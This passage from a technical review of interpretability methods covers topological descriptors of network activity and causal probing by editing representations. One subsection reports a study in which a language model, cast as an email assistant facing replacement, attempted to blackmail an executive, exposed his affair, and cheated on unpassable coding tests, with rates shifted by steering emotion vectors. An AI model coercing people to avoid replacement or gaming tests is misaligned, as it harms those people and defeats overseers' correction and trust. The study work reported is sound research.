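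Later tests on more realistic data gave mixed results. Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, criticised the use of a single fixed scale and added up the lengths of the bars instead. They studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a ResNet the sums fell from the first blocks onward, but in MobileNetV2 and SE-ResNet they fell only from about the middle. This measure isn't purely topological either. For connected components, the sum is the total length of the shortest tree that joins all the points, so it halves if the cloud shrinks to half its size.

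*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, reports that Wheeler and colleagues' results on synthetic and real data contradicted the layer-by-layer decline. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) did find the decline in networks whose layers learn by predicting one another's activity. On handwritten digits, the number of components fell across the layers, but when it began to fall and how fast depended on the architecture and the activation function. Simplification is therefore common, but the original claim that it happens "invariably" was too strong.

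A linear readout doesn't need each class to have a simple topology. Two rings lying side by side are linearly separable even though each has a hole. Simple topology isn't enough for linear separability either, since a straight line can't separate two interlocking crescents even though each has the topology of a point. Beshkov makes the same argument, but notes that trained classifiers often collapse each class almost to a single point, which is more than the readout requires.

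### Keeping only the middle distances

Neuroscientists often compare brain regions and models through representational similarity analysis. They show the same stimuli to both, compute the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli in each system, and compare the two resulting tables. This works even when the systems have different numbers of neurons or units.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, asked whether all of those distances are useful. Very small distances may be mostly noise. Very large ones may not matter much, because once a readout can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving them farther apart doesn't help. Their topological version of the analysis sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u and replaces each distance d with

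- 0 if d is at most l;
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between the thresholds;
- 1 if d is at least u.

The method first converts the distances to ranks between 0 and 1. With thresholds l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, the closest 40% of pairs count as identical and the farthest 35% as equally far apart. A pair ranked 0.5 gets a value of 0.4. Setting l to 0 and u to 1 recovers the ordinary analysis. As the two thresholds approach each other, the table of distances shows only which stimuli are neighbours. "Topology" here means this pattern of neighbours, and the method doesn't count holes.

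They tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They matched each of eight visual regions in one person to the region whose average table across the other 23 people was most similar. Accuracy was highest with the thresholds in the example above, but many other settings did about as well. Accuracy did not differ detectably between settings that emphasised topology and those that emphasised geometry (p = 0.434). It was significantly lower when both thresholds were low, so that only the closest neighbours counted.

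The second test was to identify which layer a table came from, using ten copies of a nine-layer image network, each trained from a different random starting point. Topology and geometry again did about equally well when the distances had little noise, but geometry did better when they had more. This counts against one of the motivations for the method, which was that compressing the distances would make it more robust to noise.

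The method therefore does not improve accuracy, and Lin and Kriegeskorte do not recommend it as a general replacement for the geometric analysis. Their results do show that compressing the smallest and largest distances preserves most of the information that distinguishes these regions and layers. The method can also test theories that predict a shape but not distances. For example, a theory that a brain area represents the orientation of a line on a ring predicts which orientations are neighbours, but many tables of distances would satisfy it. A purely topological test would not reveal whether the area represents vertical and horizontal lines more finely than slanted ones, because that would only stretch parts of the ring.

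For theories of this kind, Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose measuring the shortest route between two stimuli through neighbouring stimuli. They simulated 40 stimuli along a figure of eight that either crossed itself or narrowly missed doing so. Ordinary distances differed little between the two cases, but the shortest routes differed greatly because a crossing creates a shortcut. The drawback is that these routes depend on which other stimuli the experimenter included.

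### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks learn it well, and researchers have analyzed many of them to see how they do it. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with slightly different designs learn two different algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

Both algorithms first place each number on a circle. The Clock then adds the two angles, which gives another point on the circle, while the Pizza adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point inside a disc. Zhong and colleagues associated the Clock with networks that learn their attention weights, and the Pizza with networks whose attention is fixed and uniform.

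Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They start from an earlier finding that the input to each first-layer unit is approximately

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ_L and φ_R are phases that the unit learns. They then consider all the units that place the numbers on the circle in the same way. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the joint activity depends on only two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b, and it fills a disc. If the phases are independent, it depends on all four sines and cosines separately and lies on a torus. Under these assumptions, the first layer can't produce the Clock's circle.

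The disc loses some information because it maps some pairs with different sums to the same point, whereas the torus keeps them separate. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and cancel out, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs land at the centre of the disc.

To see which case occurs in practice, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs on a dial with 59 numbers. The first two designs used the two kinds of attention. The third added the representations of the two numbers, and the fourth placed them side by side. In the first three designs, most units responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal, which indicates equal phases and a disc. In the fourth, the preferred pairs were spread out, which indicates a torus.

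Persistent homology on networks with one to three layers supported this. The first layer was mostly a disc in the first three designs and a torus in the fourth, and later layers moved towards a circle of answers. The method classified some outputs as discs, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

This is good evidence against a sharp division between Clock and Pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in a trained model that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock. But the two kinds of attention do not produce identical networks, and the distributions of preferred pairs differed slightly but significantly. A measure from the 2023 study, which compares how the output depends on each input, still differed considerably between the two groups, although it couldn't classify every network correctly.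 Some units in the networks with learned attention also contained a term that depends on the sum of the two numbers, as the Clock would require.

The researchers argue that all four designs carry out versions of the same computation, because the disc is a flattened torus. Betti numbers alone could not have settled this, since a disc and a torus have different Betti numbers. The formula for the units supports the argument, and topology had the more modest role of checking the formula's predictions in hundreds of networks.

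### Telling stimuli apart

Another test of a topological descriptor is whether it identifies the stimulus. Ayhan, Nash and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Persistent Homology Pipeline for the Analysis of Neural Spike Train Data*, using recordings from the gustatory cortex of mice that licked drops of water at 14, 25 or 36 °C. Each point in their analysis is one neuron's spike train on one trial, not a population response. The distance between two trains is the smallest total of edits that turns one into the other, where adding or deleting a spike counts as 1 and moving a spike counts as q per unit of time. They computed a barcode for each trial and assigned it the temperature of the other trial with the most similar barcode. They used only connected components, because the recordings had no lasting loops.

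The analysis covered 33 groups of 4 to 30 neurons in which at least one method beat chance. In 25 groups, the barcodes classified temperature more accurately than the neurons did individually, on average. The difference was significant in 20 of the 33 groups, with the barcodes more accurate in 14 and less accurate in 6.

The average single neuron is a weak baseline because almost any method that combines several neurons should beat it. Ayhan and colleagues did not compare the barcodes with an ordinary decoder that uses the whole group. In a simulation, they do show that barcodes can detect coordination that no single neuron reveals. Two of five simulated neurons fired together for one stimulus and at different times for the other. Decoding from the barcodes was correct on 89% of trials, compared with 44 to 53% for individual neurons. However, simply comparing when those two neurons fired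 would also have distinguished the stimuli.

The barcodes from the real recordings may also depend more on how much each neuron fired than on coordination between neurons. The comparison used q = 2.005, and when q is above 2, the distance between two spike trains is just the number of spikes that don't coincide exactly. If few spikes coincide, this is close to the total number of spikes in the two trains.

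*Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli* (Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues, 2026) examines how topology changes over time. The researchers recorded several thousand neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice as they watched short videos. For each video frame, they mapped activity across the tissue and marked where it was above average. A loop in this map is a band of active tissue around a quieter patch, and is unrelated to the loops that head-direction cells trace in the space of population responses.

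Ordinary persistent homology only adds points and links as the scale grows, but active patches appear and disappear. Zigzag persistence handles this by taking each pair of consecutive frames and inserting their overlap between them. A loop that exists in one frame, in the overlap and in the next frame counts as one loop. Each bar shows when a loop formed and vanished.

The researchers converted the bars from each viewing into a list of 2,500 numbers and grouped the viewings by similarity. They scored how well the groups matched the videos, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. These are the scores for one mouse.

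| Type of video | Intact data | Frames shuffled | Positions scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.180 |
| Gaussian | 0.702 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| Waves | 0.619 | −0.005 | 0.028 |

Scores on intact data in the other four mice ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. The descriptor therefore carries much information about which video a mouse saw, and it depends on both the order of the frames and the arrangement of activity in the tissue. It is less clear whether the descriptor needs the loops, because Gardinazzi and colleagues did not test a simpler one, such as the average activity in each frame.

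The descriptor was much less useful for broader categories. A linear classifier identified the type of video with 69% accuracy in the same mouse. In one test set, 35 of the 59 viewings were naturalistic, so always guessing "naturalistic" would have scored 59%. Accuracy fell to 36% for identifying which of the five mice a recording came from.

### Shared shapes and unused loops

The activity of head-direction cells lies on a ring, and so do the answers in a network that does modular addition. The Betti numbers are the same even though one system keeps track of a heading and the other adds two numbers. Topology can rule out some accounts of a computation, as it did for the Clock's circle in the first layer, but many others are consistent with the same topology.

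Ignoring distances does have one advantage for comparing networks. An invertible linear map can change every distance in a hidden layer without changing the layer's topology or the network's output. But other changes that preserve the output do alter topology. Suppose two hidden units place colours on a ring, with responses cos θ and sin θ, and the output depends only on the first unit. Switching off the second unit flattens the ring into a line without changing any output.

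Before the switch, persistent homology would find a clear loop in this network, and a classifier could read the exact colour from it, although the output never depended on the loop. The descriptors that distinguish water temperatures or videos could also capture structure that the output doesn't depend on. The gustatory barcodes don't record which neuron is which, although a mouse's brain sends signals along particular connections from particular neurons.

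## Causal probing: changing one property inside a network

A probe or a barcode can detect structure that a network's output doesn't depend on. Causal probing tests whether the output depends on a property by using a probe to change how the network's activity represents that property.

### From a probe to an edit

In the experiment, researchers train a probe on the activity of one layer, use the probe to edit that activity, run the remaining layers on the edited version, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

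Suppose a layer has two units with activity h = (3, 2), and a linear probe for whether a noun is plural has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h onto w is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, so with a threshold of zero, the probe classifies the noun as plural. The part of h along w is 3.4 × w = (2.04, 2.72). Subtracting this part from h once removes the property (concept removal). Subtracting it twice reflects h across the probe's dividing line, so the probe classifies the noun as singular (a counterfactual intervention).

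| Edit | Activity | Projection onto w | Next unit with weights (1, 0) | Next unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Concept removal | (0.96, −0.72) | 0 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Reflection | (−1.08, −3.44) | −3.4 | −1.08 | 1.2 |

The last two columns show two possible next units. The first responds to both edits, while the second responds to neither because its weights are perpendicular to w. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so only the edits show whether the next unit uses the property the probe detects.

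Both edits have the form h − α(w·h)w, with α = 1 for removal and α = 2 for reflection. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses values of α between 0 and 1 to weaken a property by varying amounts, and compares the results with those of edits along random directions. This comparison matters because almost any large change to the activity will disturb the output somewhat.

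If the probe's direction has a clearly larger or more specific effect than random directions, the output depends on that direction at that layer, for the inputs tested. Completeness (how fully an edit changes its target) and selectivity (how little else it changes) need separate measurements.

### Erasing a property

In a real network, removing one direction is rarely enough. After the removal in the example, the activity of different nouns can still vary along (0.8, −0.6), and a new probe might tell singular from plural there. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a linear classifier, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and trains another on what remains. It repeats this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

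*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. The researchers removed six properties, one at a time, from the 768 numbers that represent each word just before BERT makes its prediction. They left the words to be predicted in the input, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal. For each property, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

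| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
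| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which scores about 59%, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the layer tested. A negative result at one layer therefore doesn't show that a network never uses a property.

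Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal (p = 0.871), but a test on six properties could have detected only a very strong correlation.

The results for parts of speech are the most convincing, because removing that information did much more harm than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little information of any kind, and random removal was nearly as harmful. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, the procedure erased the whole representation, and accuracy fell to 4.7%, as it did in the random control.

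A second control tested whether removing a property also removed unrelated information. The researchers gave BERT the correct label for the missing property and retrained its final stage. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, probably because that edit had removed other information as well.

A cruder experiment is to switch off whole units. Linear probes often single out highly selective units, such as one that responds to a single category of image. The 2022 paper *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that removing these units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases, which suggests that the networks don't rely heavily on them. In four image networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101), selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

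One likely reason is that selectivity doesn't measure how much a unit contributes. A unit with an activity of 0.1 for dogs and 0 for everything else is perfectly selective, but it adds little to the weighted sums in the next layer. Probes may still work fairly well because some selective units are also important.

### Giving a property a different value

Removing a property can show that it matters, but not whether the network uses it correctly. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The verb belongs to "the skater", so it should be "is". If BERT treated the blank as part of the relative clause "the officers love", it should choose "are" instead.

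AlterRep uses iterative nullspace projection to find several directions, in this case eight, that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. To mark a word as inside, it reflects the activity along every direction where the classifier labels the word "outside". It also multiplies the activity along all eight directions by 4. In the two-unit example, reflecting with this multiplier would give (−7.2, −11.6) instead of (−1.08, −3.44).

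Marking the gap as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb, initially 8%, by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. Neither edit had a significant effect in sentences where both nouns were singular or both were plural, where the correct verb form doesn't depend on the position of the gap. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

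Probes detected relative clauses in all 12 layers, but the edits had the expected effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. Ravfogel and colleagues treat their positive results as evidence that BERT uses this information, but they are more cautious about the negative ones because later layers are nonlinear and may transform the edited activity in ways that a linear method can't account for.

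Nonlinear probes have no single direction to reflect along. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, instead repeatedly adjust the original activity in whatever direction most reduces the difference between the probe's output and the desired one. This direction can change at each step for a nonlinear probe, whereas it always lies along w for a two-way linear probe.

They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate statement. Editing the activity towards one reading should favour the matching verb. The results suggest that a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words uses the sentence structure that the probes detect. A version trained to answer questions does not appear to use this structure, even though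 probes recovered it well. Tucker and colleagues point out that if an edit changes the probe's answer but not the model's, the probe may have learned the structure on its own.

### Editing the board in an Othello network

Board games allow a more exact test, because the rules determine what the output should be after an edit. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. The network was given neither the rules nor a board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

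Nonlinear probes recovered the contents of each square with as little as 1.7% error, compared with more than 20% for linear probes. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's prediction for that square changed. They repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards because later layers also use earlier activity that the edit hasn't changed.

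The researchers then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that can't occur in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these impossible boards from its training games, so the result is good evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal record of the board.

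A simpler edit worked just as well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled discs by colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so black discs are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

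Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity in every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method. Adding an "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network may not always rely on the complete board. From about mid-game, it sometimes reached the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover every square. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has a simpler method for nearly full boards. Yet editing the board worked in these late positions too, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network may therefore combine several methods, and a successful edit to one doesn't rule out the others.

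### Swapping activity between inputs

An interchange intervention doesn't need a probe because it takes its replacement activity from a run on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, copies part of its activity into a run on a base input, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Huang and Chang, for example, copied activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one. An advantage is that the network produces the copied values itself, although it may not produce them in combination with the rest of the base activity.

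The difficulty is deciding what to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a small network that checks whether two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), are both true. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, and the network answers "true" if the two hidden activities add up to more than 1.8.

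The base input (0, 1) gives hidden activity of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first unit's activity from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer remains "false". It would have changed to "true" if that unit stored the first input. If we undo the rotation before copying, the two responses become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network therefore stores the first input separately, along a direction that involves both units.

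Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow and uses it to predict the answer after each swap. The search then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange accuracy.

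Perfect interchange accuracy does not always show what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In the first, a network judged whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched, and the swapped subspaces represented whether each pair matched. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. The subspace seemed to represent whether the word in the first sentence implied its replacement, as "dog" implies "mammal", but closer analysis showed that it stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

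This search finds the direction whose replacement best changes the output, whereas a probe finds the direction that best predicts a property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore uses the search as a reference for judging directions found by probes. In the language model Llama-2-7B, it swaps a single direction between a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and one about someone born in the 1980s, then measures how far the predicted decade moves. *iLens* (2026) runs a broader test of whether one swap changes several related answers. It replaces the representation of France with that of China and asks the model about the capital, language and continent.

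A recent attempt with a newer version of the method mostly failed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search so that it also learns how many dimensions to swap. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used this version to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, such as the 1 that passes to the tens column when the ones column adds up to 15. The researchers tested a language model at two stages of its training. They trained the swap on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 new ones.

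The swapped subspaces took up about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Even so, the swap changed the answer to the one predicted for the other carry in only one of 64 test pairs (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight of 64 (12.5%) for the other. The model may still use the carry. It may store the carry in a form that a swap at one layer can't capture, or later layers may work it out again from the digits.

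### Steering a large language model with emotion vectors

Edits can also have large effects on complex behaviour in large commercial models. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text.

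Projecting activity onto such a vector measures how strongly the model represents that emotion. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activity while the model runs. Unlike reflection, it shifts the activity by the same amount regardless of its starting value. The strengths below are fractions of the activity's average length.

The first experiment tested the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. At strength 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of its comparisons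 with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector.

In this experiment, the correlation between a vector's activity and the original ratings closely predicted how much steering with that vector changed the ratings (r = 0.85 across 35 emotions). In BERT, by contrast, how well a property could be decoded was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. But Sofroniew and colleagues correlated each vector's activity with the behaviour itself, whereas Elazar and colleagues measured how well a probe could detect a property of the text.

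In the second experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version showed too many signs of recognising the scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot attempted blackmail in 22% of runs.

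| Vector | Steering away (−0.05) | Steering towards (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

Equally strong pushes had opposite effects, so a general disturbance of the activity can't explain the results. The fall from 22% to 0% suggests that blackmail in ordinary runs also depends on activity along the "desperate" direction. Without steering, that activity was higher for versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail.

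The vectors also affected cheating on programming tasks. The researchers gave the model seven tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example of this cheating, the model's text showed no clear sign of desperation.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the representations lack many of the functions that emotions have in animals. The vectors change the output, but they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way biological emotions do.

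Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added the "angry" vector at a strength of about 0.025, and became less common at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with. The researchers didn't score this as blackmail, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model behaved better.

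## How far causal probing can be trusted

An edit must change the targeted property and leave others alone before a change in the model's output can show that the model uses that property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure how well edits meet both conditions.

### Scoring an edit

Canby and colleagues use validation probes to check the effect of an edit to a model's activity, because researchers can't read directly from that activity whether the model now represents a noun as singular or plural. These probes are separate classifiers trained on different sentences from those used to design the edit. After the edit, one probe estimates the probability of each value of the targeted property, and another does the same for a property that should not have changed.

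Completeness measures how close the validation probe's estimate of the targeted property is to the intended estimate after an edit. It is one minus the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Suppose an edit should turn a singular noun into a plural one, and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%. The distance from the intended 100% is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. If the edit should remove the property instead, the intended probability is 50% for each value, and the distance is doubled so that scores still run from 0 to 1. If the probe still gives one value 90%, the distance is 0.4 before doubling, so completeness is 0.2.

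Selectivity measures how little the estimate for the other property moves, relative to the largest move possible. If the probability that another noun is singular falls from 90% to 63%, it has moved by 0.27 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.7. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which describes a probe instead of an edit, is a different measure.)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S). A completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.7 give a reliability of 0.79. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is close to 0, while the ordinary average of its scores would be about 0.5.

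### Six methods on five models

Canby and colleagues tested edits on sentences from Wikipedia such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The edits were meant to alter how the model represented the number (singular or plural) of the subject, but not that of the noun just before the verb, here "keys".

These two properties are correlated in ordinary English. In test sentences with such a noun, the noun was singular about 86% of the time when the subject was singular and 71% of the time when the subject was plural. The researchers balanced the training data for the validation probes to remove this correlation. They left it in the data used to design the edits, because in practice researchers can't always control for every correlation.

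Of the six methods, two (iterative nullspace projection and RLACE) remove a property along linear directions, and a third, AlterRep, reverses it along such directions. The other three (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) use the gradient of a nonlinear probe to move the property to the desired value, while limiting how much each unit's activity can change. Every method has a strength setting, and the table gives the reliability in each model's final layer at the best setting.

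| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

PGD and AutoAttack scored within 0.05 of FGSM on the three models where the researchers tried them. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in every layer of every model, except in BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep was more reliable. Researchers designed many causal probing methods with BERT in mind, but these results suggest that BERT is a poor guide to other models.

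Whether removing or reversing a property worked better depended on the model. AlterRep, which reverses the property, did better than nullspace projection, which removes it, on BERT and GPT-2 but worse on all three Pythia models.

The removal methods tended to be more selective than complete. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the methods' design, which aims to limit collateral damage, and to the possibility that linear removal misses information stored nonlinearly. The scoring may also contribute. Ordinary sentences have either singular or plural subjects, so a validation probe is never trained on activity that lacks this information. When the information is removed, the probe may still confidently estimate singular or plural for arbitrary reasons.

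*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warned that more powerful edits might be more complete but cause more collateral damage. Within each method, raising the strength did generally increase completeness and lower selectivity. But the nonlinear methods lost only a little selectivity as they became more complete, so the warning is not a good reason to prefer linear edits.

More complete edits also had larger effects on behaviour. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. Edits that reversed the subject's number could reduce this to nearly zero, while edits that removed the number had a smaller effect. However, the nonlinear edits lowered accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped. A researcher who picks the strength with the largest effect on behaviour may therefore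 pick an edit that also changes too much other information.

### When probes check the work of probes

Completeness and selectivity scores depend on validation probes, which are classifiers with the same weaknesses as any other probe. A validation probe may rely on information that the model never uses. An edit could then completely change the probe's estimate without affecting anything the model uses, or leave the estimate unchanged while disrupting the representation of the property that the model does use.

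Nonlinear validation probes might favour nonlinear edits. To check this, Canby and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on BERT and the smallest Pythia model with linear validation probes, and the ranking of the methods was very similar. But AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank, so the choice of validation probe has some effect.

A more serious limitation is that the selectivity score covers only one other property. An edit could garble the verb's tense or the subject's identity and still get a perfect score. In addition, about 83% of the sentences had no second noun before the verb, so they contributed nothing to this score. The researchers acknowledge that their task is simple and recommend testing tasks with more properties and more possible values.

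### Damage to correlated properties

Probes can pick up correlated properties even in favourable conditions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a setting that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended concept's features. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

Suppose a representation has two units. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the second encodes the number of the preceding noun in the same way. Because the two usually match, the probe for subject number learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), and an edit along that direction also changes the second unit.

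| Sentence | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Both nouns singular | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Singular subject, plural second noun | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |

When the nouns match in number, the edit is unselective because it nearly erases both properties. When they differ, the edit is incomplete because it leaves most of the subject's number in place, and it also exaggerates the other noun's number.

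One response is to use better removal methods. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) note that nullspace projection randomly changes the activity, and propose mean projection and LEACE as replacements. Mean projection removes the direction that joins the average activity of the two classes.

These methods can reduce unnecessary damage, but they don't separate correlated properties. If singular subjects usually come with singular second nouns, the class averages differ in the number of both nouns, and the direction between them mixes the two, as the probe's direction did. Balancing the training data fixes this, but only for properties the researcher has thought to label.

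Canby and colleagues also point out that the earlier criticism concerned whether a model could be retrained to use a property after its linear removal. Causal probing keeps the model's weights fixed and tests whether the model already uses the property, so information that only a retrained model could recover may not matter.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more deceptive problem with swapping activity between inputs. A swap can make a model behave as if a property had changed, even though the model doesn't normally use the swapped subspace to handle that property.

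Suppose a layer has three units, and the output is 2 × (second unit) + (third unit). The first and third units are 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent. The second unit is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every ordinary input, so the output on those inputs equals the third unit.

Suppose an input without the property produces activity (−1, 0, −1), and an input with it produces (1, 0, 1). We swap only the part of the activity along the direction halfway between the first and second units.

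| Part swapped | Activity after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Mixture of first and second | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The mixed direction changes the output because it takes information from the first unit, which the output ignores, and passes it through the second, which is normally inactive. A search for the direction that best controls the output could easily select this one. Swapping the first two units separately reveals the problem, because neither swap affects the output on its own.

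Makelov and colleagues conclude that such swaps need additional evidence, not that they are unsuitable for interpreting models. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating swaps, and that whether it counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

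The point about definitions is fair. The mixed direction does control the output, which is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. But causal probing is usually meant to show how the model normally computes its answer, and a researcher with that aim would be misled.

### Activity the network never produces

The dormant unit in the example had a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits often push activity outside its natural range.

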